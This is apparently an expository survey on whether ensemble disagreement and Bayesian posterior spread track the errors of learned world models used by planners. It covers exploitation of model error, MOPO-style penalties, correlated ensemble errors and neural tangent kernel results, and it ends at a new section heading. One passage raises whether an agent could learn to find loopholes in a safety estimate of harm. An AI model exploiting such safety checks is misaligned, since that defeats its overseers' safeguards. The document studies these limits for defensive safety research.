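# Whether ensemble and Bayesian uncertainty grows where learned world models are wrong

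## How disagreement between models is meant to protect a planner

A world model, in machine learning, is a learned function that predicts what an environment will do next, given its present state and an action. For a walking robot the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action the torque at each motor. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the general case as a probability distribution with learned parameters $\theta$,

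$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $o_{t+1}$ the next observation and $r_t$ the reward, a number that scores the step for the task at hand. If the sensors show everything that matters, state and observation are the same thing. If they show only part of it, as a camera does, the model has to infer a state from the history so far, and the prediction then runs in an internal ("latent") representation. Engineers fit the parameters to recorded transitions: this state, this action, then that state and that reward.

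An agent can use such a model to try out plans without acting. It feeds the first action of a plan into the model, uses the predicted next state as the input for the second action, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The plan's predicted value is the sum of the rewards predicted along the rollout, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The simplest planner draws a few thousand action sequences at random, rolls each one out, takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted value, and repeats the process from the state it reaches. Other methods use rollouts to train a policy, a rule mapping states to actions. The difference matters little here, so "plan" will refer to both action sequences and policies.

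A plan's predicted value is its true value plus an error, so choosing the plan with the highest prediction favours plans whose error is large and positive, even if the model is good. Suppose a thousand plans are all worth exactly 0, and the model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The chosen plan will have a predicted value of about 3.2 on average but a true value of 0, and searching more plans widens this gap.

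Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines two models of the same environment as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that any set of policies rich enough to allow small continuous changes contains such a reversal, unless the learned model ranks all policies exactly as the true dynamics do or scores them all the same. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not rule out reversals.

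The size of the reversal depends heavily on how far ahead the planner looks. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities are never off by more than 0.01 in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event). The paper's formula then limits the reversal to about 0.8 out of a possible total return of 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the limit is about 50 out of a possible 100, which is a weak guarantee.

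An error of 0.01 everywhere is a generous assumption, because models tend to be accurate near their training data and get worse away from it. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed set of records and cannot go back to the environment to correct a mistake. When a plan looks better than anything in the records, it is often because the plan enters a region the records do not cover. Good average accuracy on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a planner can use the model safely. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) makes the same point about the safety of world models generally.

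### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and two kinds of uncertainty

The defence studied here is to train several models and distrust plans on which they disagree. The most common way to get several models is a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights and with the data in different random orders. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* and suggested using five networks. Each network predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$ for every quantity, and is trained to give high probability to the observed outcomes. Every network is trained on all the data. The older practice of giving each network its own random resample made results worse in their experiments, and they suggest this can happen because a resample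 contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

To get a single prediction from $M$ networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average the means and compute the variance of the pooled distribution. Rearranged, that variance has two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

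The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and would remain even if the dynamics were perfectly known. For example, a wheel on loose gravel slips by a different amount each time. The second part is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the dynamics and which more data would reduce. A planner has reason to treat them differently because it can weigh a known risk using a correct predicted average, but the average itself may be wrong when the dynamics are unknown. Below, "disagreement" means the second part or its square root, the standard deviation of the members' predictions for one input.

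A Bayesian neural network also provides a set of models. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights, and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule to give a posterior. Each draw of weights from the posterior is a complete network, so a handful of draws can serve as an ensemble, with the spread of their predictions as the disagreement. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so it has to be approximated. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that the quality of the resulting uncertainty depends on how crude the approximation is and on whether the prior was right. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be reliable on data that differ from the training data if the true model lies outside the family considered.

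Disagreement is expected to rise where the models are wrong because ensemble members agree near the data, where they have all had to fit the same records. Farther away they have no shared records to fit, so their different random starts should lead them to extrapolate differently. Agreement near the data is a fairly safe assumption, but random starts may not produce enough variety for the members to diverge elsewhere. Disagreement also compares the members only with one another, so it cannot reveal an error that they all make.

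### Who relies on disagreement

Model disagreement is used to protect planners mainly in model-based reinforcement learning, where agents plan or train inside a learned world model. MOPO, the algorithm of Yu, Thomas and colleagues, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward. MOReL, published the same year by Kidambi and colleagues, adds a rule that ends a rollout early when the ensemble's disagreement is high, as described in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) traces the same principle through this family of methods and includes newer latent world models, such as Dreamer and TD-MPC, among those open to exploitation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) treats every function that stays within a chosen multiple of the predicted uncertainty around the mean prediction as a plausible model, and looks for policies that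 are safe under the worst of these models. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want a verifier to certify an AI system against a safety specification relative to a world model, which may be one model, a set of models or a distribution over them. They observe that many learned models are "confidently incorrect in novel situations", so for learned world models they propose using Bayesian inference to get a distribution over theories of the world and taking its spread into account when checking safety. If the spread is small where the theories are wrong, the certificate will rest on the same mistake.

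### The exact condition for protection

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a plan $\pi$, the return it would earn on average in the real environment, and $V_i(\pi)$ its value according to member $i$. The most cautious use of an ensemble is worst-case planning over the set: give each plan the lowest value that any member predicts for it, and choose the plan for which this lowest value is highest. The lowest value is a true lower bound under one condition:

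$$\min_i V_i(\pi) \le V(\pi) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad V_i(\pi) \le V(\pi)\ \text{for at least one member } i.$$

This means at least one member must not overestimate the plan, since a minimum is at or below a number exactly when one of its entries is.

In some ways this asks for little. No member has to be accurate. A member that is absurdly gloomy about a plan satisfies the condition as well as one that gets it right, and different members can do the work for different plans. When the condition holds for the plan that the planner chooses, $\hat\pi$, then

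$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \min_i V_i(\hat\pi) \ge \min_i V_i(\pi)\quad\text{for every other plan } \pi,$$

so the result is at least as good as the best floor on offer.

In practice, the condition has to hold for nearly every plan the planner can reach, because the planner searches for plans with a high floor, and a plan that every member overrates has one. If the condition held for 99.9% of plans, a search through ten thousand could still turn up ten exceptions, and those would be strong candidates to be chosen.

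Some theoretical work assumes that the condition holds. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm given by any member is then at least as high as the true probability. Their formal version keeps every theory whose posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior probability of itself and all likelier theories. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability under the theories kept, however long the agent runs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent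 that takes the most probable world models until they cover a set share of its belief, say 95%, and follows the policy whose lowest value under any of those models is highest. The agent can also defer to a trusted mentor. They prove that, if it is sufficiently pessimistic, the agent will with high probability never cause an event that has not happened before.

Both results need the true world to be among the candidates with some prior weight. They also involve a tradeoff between caution and freedom to act, which Bengio and colleagues measured in a toy problem. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms, and the machine "exploded" if a reward passed a threshold. The 1,024 candidate theories started out equally likely, so a guarantee at the 95% level would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action. With a large $\alpha$, it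 usually underestimated the danger of actions that truly had an even chance of causing an explosion. The paper leaves open what happens once a neural network estimates these probabilities, including whether an agent could learn to find loopholes in the estimate.

With an ensemble of five neural networks, nobody assumes that one of them is the true world, and training does not ensure that at least one will avoid overestimating a given plan. Whether one does is an empirical question.

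### The penalty version

Many algorithms do not take a minimum over members. They use one prediction and subtract something for uncertainty. MOPO supplies the best-known justification. Write $T$ for the true dynamics and $\hat T$ for the learned ones, and for each state and action let

$$G^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')],$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the true value of continuing with policy $\pi$ from state $s'$. So $G^\pi$ measures how much better the predicted next state is than the real one, in terms of what the policy could earn from there. Yu, Thomas and colleagues show that the model's total overestimate of a policy is $\gamma$ times the sum of these terms, discounted and averaged over the rollouts that the policy produces *in the model*. If every step's reward drops by at least $\gamma|G^\pi|$, the remaining total cannot exceed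 the true return.

Nobody can compute $G^\pi$, because it contains the true value function. The next step is to replace it by something larger that depends only on the error of the dynamics. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, $|G^\pi|$ is at most $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times a total-variation distance between $\hat T(s,a)$ and $T(s,a)$. Now suppose there is a function $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as that distance for *every* state and action. Yu, Thomas and colleagues call it an admissible error estimator. Then

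$$V(\pi) \ \ge\ \text{the model's value of } \pi \text{ with reward } \tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c.$$

A planner that maximises the penalised value maximises a lower bound on the true value. The policy $\hat\pi$ it finds also provably satisfies $V(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \{V(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\}$, where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along the policy's rollouts in the model. So the planner does nearly as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small.

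This protection depends on $u$ being admissible, which it isn't known to be in practice. The practical version of MOPO sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member outputs for its own prediction, a choice that MOPO acknowledges "lacks theoretical guarantees". This measures the members' estimates of noise rather than their disagreement. MOReL instead measures disagreement, using the largest distance between two members' mean predictions. The theoretical $\lambda$ is also too harsh to use. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, it is 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 at a step would cancel nearly all the reward there. Users therefore tune $\lambda$ by hand. MOPO recommends raising it if $u$ underestimates the true error, but users would need to know the true error to tell whether it does.

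### Two plans

A small example shows how the condition can fail. Three members score two plans:

| Plan | True value | Members' predictions | Lowest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.82 |
| B | −10 | 8, 8.2, 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 0.12 |

Plan A meets the condition because two of the three members do not overestimate it, so its floor of 4 is valid. All three members overestimate plan B by about 18, so its floor of 7.9 is far above the true value. The worst-case planner picks B because its floor is higher.

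A penalty does no better. The ensemble members disagree more about A than about B, so subtracting $\lambda$ times the standard deviation from the mean lowers A's score more. A larger $\lambda$ therefore widens the lead of B, the disastrous plan.

If one of the predictions for B were −3 instead, the planner would pick A. That is the right choice, even though −3 is not a valid lower bound on B's true value of −10. Any prediction for B below 4, the lowest prediction for A, would have led to the same choice. But if the lowest prediction for A had been −5, the planner would have picked B and received −10. An ensemble can therefore improve a planner's choices, even often, without ever giving a lower bound that is reliable for a new set of plans.

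### Four readings of "uncertainty grows"

The claim that uncertainty grows where a model is wrong can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest interpretation of disagreement is that it detects *novelty*, meaning that it is higher on inputs unlike the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues test for something similar when they ask whether a network "knows what it knows", and they treat this as separate from calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Novelty does not always coincide with error. A model may extrapolate correctly to a speed absent from its training data, and it may be wrong in the middle of that data if its form cannot express the true dynamics.

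A second reading is that disagreement *ranks* errors, meaning it is higher where the error is higher. MOReL's cut-off requires roughly this, plus a threshold in the right place. But a ranking doesn't show how large the errors are, because disagreement could be a hundredth of the error everywhere and still rank the errors perfectly.

Disagreement also *sizes* errors if its magnitude matches theirs. A tuned penalty only needs disagreement to be proportional to error, since $\lambda$ can absorb a constant factor between them, but not one that is 2 near the data and 50 in the regions the planner tends to visit.

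The last reading is that disagreement *bounds* errors, meaning that some fixed multiple of it is at least as large as the error for every plan in reach. The MOPO theorem requires this of $u$, and worst-case planning requires the equivalent, in terms of values, of the members. A bound does not imply the other readings. A constant, enormous $u$ bounds every error but is useless because it penalises every step equally. Disagreement that matches the size of errors on average may also fail to bound them, since an average allows exceptions and optimising over plans tends to find them.

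### Measures

The usual measure of how well disagreement ranks test cases by error is the Spearman rank correlation, $\rho$. It is the ordinary correlation between the cases' ranks by disagreement and their ranks by error: 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) report values between 0.61 and 0.82 for ensemble standard deviation against true prediction error in two simulated robots.

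$\rho$ can be high even when disagreement misses the single worst case. If disagreement ranks a thousand plans perfectly by error, except that the plan with the largest error has the lowest disagreement, the correlation is still $1 - 6/1001$, or about 0.994. A planner that favours agreement could still choose that plan.

Coverage helps show whether a model's predicted uncertainty is the right size. It is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. A 95% interval, which for a Gaussian is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, should contain the true outcome 95% of the time. If 95% intervals contain 70% of outcomes, they are too narrow. Coverage is an average over the inputs the experimenters chose, so high coverage on familiar data doesn't by itself show that the intervals are wide enough on unfamiliar data.

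The ratio of mean absolute error to predicted standard deviation indicates how far the predicted uncertainty is from the right size. If errors follow a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so a calibrated Gaussian prediction gives a ratio of about 0.80. A ratio of 1.6 means that the predicted standard deviation is half of what it should be, and a ratio of 8 means that it is a tenth. The 0.80 benchmark changes if the errors are not Gaussian. A standard deviation based only on disagreement between ensemble members leaves out the noise in the environment, so in a noisy environment it would look too small against observed outcomes even if it captured epistemic uncertainty exactly.

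All three measures usually apply to the predicted next state, whereas the condition for protection applies to the value of a whole plan. How much a state error changes that value depends on the situation, since a one-centimetre position error that is harmless in the middle of a floor can cause a fall at the top of a staircase.

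## Theory of ensembles: which errors disagreement can show

Algebra settles part of the question before any experiment. Take a single input. Let $y$ be the true value of the quantity the members predict, $f_1,\dots,f_M$ their predictions and $\bar f$ the average prediction. Each member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

$$f_i - y = (f_i-\bar f) + (\bar f-y).$$

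Square this and average over the members. The cross term contains the average of $f_i-\bar f$, which is zero, so it drops out. Rearranging the rest gives

$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{squared error of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-y)^2}_{\text{members' average squared error}} - \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the last term "ambiguity", and the identity is now called the ambiguity decomposition.

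Suppose the true value $y$ is 0 and three members predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Their average squared error is 4.007 and their disagreement is 0.007. Subtracting the second from the first gives 4, the squared error of the average prediction. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.08, so the error of the average prediction is about 24 times the spread. If all three predictions rose by 200, the disagreement would still be 0.007, because it depends on how far the predictions are from their average, not from $y$.

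The ensemble's squared error is never negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby used this fact for active learning, where a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled next. If members disagree strongly on an input, some of them must be wrong about it. Planning relies on the converse, that members that agree are accurate, and Krogh and Vedelsby warned that this does not follow. They noted that a strongly biased ensemble consists of very similar functions, which agree even outside the training set. But when they trained five small networks on a square wave, each on 160 of 200 random examples, they found a fairly strong correlation between error and disagreement, so the converse can roughly hold in practice.

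An ensemble's average can also be accurate when its members disagree strongly. If two members predict −2 and 2 and the truth is 0, their disagreement is 4 but their average is exactly right. A planner that penalises disagreement would needlessly avoid plans that rely on this average.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that this form of the identity holds only for squared error and a plain average. They prove a similar identity for many other losses, including the cross-entropy loss used for predicting categories, provided the rule for combining members suits the loss. The expected loss is then the average bias plus the average variance minus a disagreement term, which again does not depend on the true label. Disagreement can therefore miss errors that all members share, whether the world model predicts discrete codes or joint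 angles.

### Correlated errors

To see how much error disagreement misses, suppose each member's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho_e$ (the subscript keeps it apart from the Spearman coefficient). The squared error of the average collects $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-y)^2\big]=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho_e\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\Big(\rho_e+\frac{1-\rho_e}{M}\Big).$$

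The members' average squared error is $\sigma^2$, so the ambiguity decomposition gives the expected disagreement by subtraction:

$$\mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2(1-\rho_e)\Big(1-\frac1M\Big).$$

In units of $\sigma^2$:

| Correlation $\rho_e$ | Squared error, 5 members | Disagreement, 5 members | Squared error, 100 members | Disagreement, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
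| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.901 | 0.099 |

When members' errors are independent, disagreement overstates the error of their average, and adding members quickly shrinks that error toward zero. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, though, going from five members to a hundred cuts the squared error of the average by only 2%. Disagreement settles near $0.1\sigma^2$, which precisely estimates the variance of the errors members don't share but doesn't measure their shared error.

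The middle row, a useful benchmark, describes an ideal ensemble in which the truth is one more independent draw from the same distribution as the members' predictions. Each member's error is its prediction minus the same truth, so any two members' errors have a correlation of exactly 0.5. With many members, disagreement then equals the expected squared error of the average. Disagreement understates that error when the correlation is above 0.5 and overstates it when the correlation is below 0.5.

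Even this ideal ensemble gives worst-case planning only limited protection against overestimates. If the five members predict a plan's value, the true value is equally likely to have any rank from first to sixth among the six values, so all five members overestimate a given plan one time in six. With independent Gaussian errors, that probability would be 1 in 32. With an error correlation of 0.9, it is about 35%, and using a hundred members only reduces it to about 20%. These probabilities are for a plan chosen at random, before any search by the planner, which can favor plans that every member overestimates.

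A tuned $\lambda$ can make up for a high correlation only if it is the same everywhere. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is constant but $\rho_e$ is 0 near the data and 0.9 in a region the planner tends to choose. With five members, the ensemble mean's squared error is 4.6 times higher in that region and the disagreement is ten times lower, so disagreement ranks the two regions in the wrong order. Later experiments measure how much of the error members share in actual world models.

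The calculation assumed errors with mean zero. If the members also share a bias $b$, the squared error of the average grows by $b^2$, but the disagreement does not change. Training members to disagree more is not an easy fix, because it is hard to raise disagreement without also affecting bias (*A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning*, 2021).

### Where shared error comes from

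Members of a deep ensemble share the same training data, architecture, loss and regularisation (methods such as weight decay and early stopping that keep a network from fitting noise). They differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, list five sources of epistemic uncertainty. Two are forms of bias. Approximation error occurs when no network in the family matches the truth, and estimation bias occurs when training on limited data with regularisation lands systematically away from the best network available. Two are forms of variance, since a different sample of records or a different seed would have produced a different model. The last is a change in the world between training and use. They consider estimation bias the neglected one, since a large enough network can represent almost any function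 but still has to learn it from finite data. Regularisation also trades variance for bias, so it can make an ensemble more accurate while disagreement shows less of the remaining error.

The variance splits exactly. Writing $D$ for the dataset and $\omega$ for the seed,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{D,\omega}(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_\omega(f\mid D)\big]}_{\text{from seeds}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_\omega[f\mid D]\big)}_{\text{from data}}.$$

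A deep ensemble holds $D$ fixed, so it estimates only the first term.

A network's predicted noise can include its bias. The network learns its noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ from the gaps between its predictions and the observed outcomes, and those gaps contain both noise and the network's own error. Jiménez and colleagues reproduce a derivation showing that the expected $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. MOPO's practical penalty uses the predicted noise, so it may pick up bias that disagreement misses, which would make it more useful than its label suggests. But the network can learn this only where it has outcomes to compare with, so in a region without records the predicted noise is an extrapolation.

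Their synthetic example has one input between 0 and 1 and the output

$$y=\sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\Big)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise variance } x^4.$$

The curve oscillates fast with almost no noise below about $x=0.4$, and is smooth but noisy above it. An ensemble of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, fails to recover the oscillations. In the oscillating region, the ensemble predicts far too much noise and its members disagree little, even though their average prediction is plainly wrong. This region is within the range of the training data, which are sparser there but not absent.

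To measure the missing variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The average variance across these networks was 0.041 with 100 training points and 0.013 with 500, while a deep ensemble estimated 0.007 and 0.004. The ensemble's average bias was 0.147 and 0.100. Bias is in the units of $y$ and variance is in squared units, so these biases should be compared with the ensemble's standard deviations, about 0.08 and 0.06. On average, the bias was larger than the spread, but less than twice as large. This comparison is rough because the reported standard deviations of the ensemble's variances exceed the variances themselves, and because averaging over the whole range dilutes the problem, which is on the left side. The bias was also largely uncorrelated with the uncertainty estimates, which is more worrying for a planner because no choice of $\lambda$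 can fix it.

They repeated the exercise on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, split into 100 separate subsets to see how the predicted duration changed with the data. By their count, a deep ensemble underestimated the total variance for about 80% of test trips. The discrepancy disappeared when they compared the ensemble only with the variance from random seeds. Their averages imply that the ensemble captured about 64% of the total variance.

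### The frequentist defence

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a more favorable conclusion from similar facts. They study the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, a standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification. It measures how much learning the true parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. Its definition requires the exact posterior, but they show that a bootstrap can replace it. The bootstrap retrains the model many times, randomly reweighting the training examples each time, and measures the spread of the predicted probabilities. As the data grow, the ratio of the true mutual information to this estimate tends to 1.

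The bootstrap estimate splits into a part from reweighting the data and a part from random seeds. A deep ensemble's disagreement is nearly the same as the seed part, except that its members train on the full data. Jain and Bates measured both parts in four classification tasks: two on everyday images, one on skin lesions and one on news articles. The data part was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part. The ensemble's disagreement was 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part, and the two ranked test cases similarly, with Spearman correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. Together, these ratios suggest that a deep ensemble captured between 54% and 78% of the full estimate.

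The taxi result falls in the same range, so the two groups hardly disagree about the variance. Jain and Bates stress that ensembles capture most of it, while Jiménez and colleagues stress that some is missed. For planning, Jain and Bates's emphasis seems right, as long as the shortfall, which is less than a factor of two, is fairly even.

The main difference is over bias. Jain and Bates's theorem assumes that the model family contains the true probabilities and that the data identify the parameters. Bias then vanishes in the limit, leaving only variance. They acknowledge that both assumptions can look tenuous for deep networks and that the result is only asymptotic. The theorem is least reliable for a planner that reaches states unlike those in the data, because data from familiar states may never identify the parameters that matter elsewhere. How a Bayesian posterior behaves when the true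 probabilities lie outside the model family is a separate problem.

### Disagreement that reflects training

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) presents two theorems about cases where ensemble disagreement has no fixed relation to what the data leave unknown.

In the first case, every training input is of type 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. The task is to predict the label of a type 1 input. That label equals a hidden bit 90% of the time, and the bit is also a fair coin flip. Type 0 records carry no information about the bit, so the epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, stays at 0.368 nats however many of them are collected. A few type 1 observations would remove most of it.

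Young proves that an ensemble's disagreement nevertheless tends to zero with enough training, under three assumptions:

- The family of predictors contains the correct Bayesian prediction, and that prediction is the only one that minimises the expected loss over the whole population of problems.
- Training converges to it from every seed.
- The disagreement measure is bounded and continuous, and is zero when the members coincide.

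In the example, the best single prediction is 50%, and all members learn to predict it. Faithful samples from the posterior would instead be split, with half predicting 90% and half 10%, and their disagreement would be correct. In Young's experiment with eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

Two things limit what the theorem implies for planners. First, it covers networks trained across many problems, with the answer at the query point supplied each time, as in meta-learning. The closest case in this field would be a world model that is trained on many simulated environments and must infer from context which one it is in. An ensemble trained on one robot's log has no such answers for regions the robot never visited. Second, the members' 50% prediction in the example is the right probability given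 their information, so they are not confidently wrong. A planner that uses total predicted uncertainty would still account for the risk, whereas one that penalises only disagreement would treat it as a gamble with known odds.

The second theorem concerns the opposite situation, in which many different models fit the data perfectly. Consider a linear model with more weights than records and no noise. Training starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$ and follows the gradient of the squared error. Each gradient is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes the weights in directions that no training input has. Those weights keep their random starting values, and the variance of the members' predictions at a query $x$ is

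$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that points in directions absent from the data.

Suppose the two inputs are speed and load, and every record has load zero. For a query with load 1, the members' predictions have standard deviation $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the true effect of load is 5, the members will be wrong by about 5 and disagree by about 0.1. A different $\alpha$ would change the disagreement even with the same data. If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct one, a factor that can be large or small. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 records and 256 members, and found a median deviation of 1.9%.

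Young concludes that disagreement tracks optimisation rather than uncertainty, which seems too harsh for the linear case. Under a prior that treats all directions alike, the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every query, so disagreement ranks queries exactly as the correct posterior variance does, even though it gets the size of the uncertainty wrong. The theorem does undermine Jiménez and colleagues' advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on what is unknown, because disagreement exceeds the true uncertainty when $\alpha$ is large enough.

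### Very wide networks

Neural networks are not linear, but very wide ones train almost as if they were. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to work out what an infinitely wide ensemble predicts. The central object is the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$, which measures how much a training step on $x'$ moves the output at $x$. If $f_0$ is the random function that a network computes before training, and $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets, then after training to convergence on squared error

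$$f(x)=\underbrace{\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y}_{\text{same for every member}}+\underbrace{f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{different for each member}}.$$

Only the first part depends on the targets, and every member shares it. The second part, which determines the disagreement, is the random starting function minus whatever training corrected. So in this limit, disagreement depends on where the records lie, on the architecture and on the initialisation, and would be the same whether the recorded dynamics were gentle or violent. If the shared part extrapolates badly, all members have that error in common.

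He et al. show that this distribution has no Bayesian interpretation for a standard ensemble, because the starting functions vary according to one kernel and training corrects them according to another, while a posterior would need the two to be proportional. Training only the last layer fixes this. He et al. propose another fix, which is to add a fixed random function to each network before training, chosen to supply the missing variation. Each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process, a prior over functions in which the kernel sets how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. They prove that the modified ensemble makes more conservative predictions than the standard one in the infinite-width limit, and report that it can do better on out-of-distribution tests.

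This result favours ensembles. If the true function were a draw from this prior, the posterior variance would equal the expected squared error of the posterior mean, as in the benchmark with correlation 0.5. But the repaired ensemble's variance formula still contains no targets. It measures distance from the data according to the kernel, and whether that distance matches the error depends on how well the kernel describes the world.

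*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) points out that at finite width the kernel differs from member to member, which adds to the spread. The first part of the formula then also varies between members, so the targets do begin to influence disagreement.

It is less clear that this extra spread represents uncertainty. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study random-feature models, which can be seen as networks in which only the last layer is trained and the earlier layers stay random. They prove that when each member has more features than there are data points, the average of infinitely many members equals a single infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite model and its infinitely wide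 version, which is the effect of more capacity. Averaging a large ensemble removes this difference but does not reduce the infinitely wide model's error.

Earlier analyses had found that this variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, which would make it a reasonable measure of uncertainty. Dern and colleagues attribute that finding to the assumption that the features are Gaussian. With the rectified linear units common in practice and few input dimensions, a feature's values at the training points can determine its value everywhere else, leaving no independent variation at new inputs. Their theorems hold exactly for models without regularisation and approximately for models with a little regularisation. Their experiments with trained neural networks showed the same pattern less sharply.

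### When members have to diverge away from the data

These results show when the original intuition is correct that members extrapolate differently where they have no records. The members have to start out different at the query, and training must not remove that difference, but either condition can fail.

Distance from the data alone doesn't preserve disagreement. In the example with speed and load, if the records cover speeds between 0 and 1, a query at speed 10 with load zero is far outside the data. But it points in a direction the data cover, so $P_N x$ is zero and every member gives the same answer. If air drag makes the real response level off at high speed, all members are wrong by the same amount and their disagreement is zero. For wide networks, the kernel plays the role of direction, and members converge wherever the architecture and the records together largely determine the prediction,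 whether or not the real system follows the same pattern there.

Regularisation can also erase the starting differences between members. In the linear model, ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights in unseen directions towards zero, so they lose their random starting values. When trained to convergence, all members become the same model and agree on every query, including those with a load they have never seen. The effect is weaker in real networks, because they have many solutions and training usually stops earlier, but weight decay still makes the members more alike.

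A known countermeasure is to regularise each member towards its own random starting point rather than towards zero. He et al. use a version called randomised priors to handle noisy data. With suitable weights and added noise on the targets, it yields exact posterior samples for models that are linear in their parameters. Members built this way will diverge in unseen directions, but the scale of the random starting functions still determines how far, and the designer has to choose that scale without data from the region in question.

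## Theory and exact computation: what Bayesian networks believe away from their data

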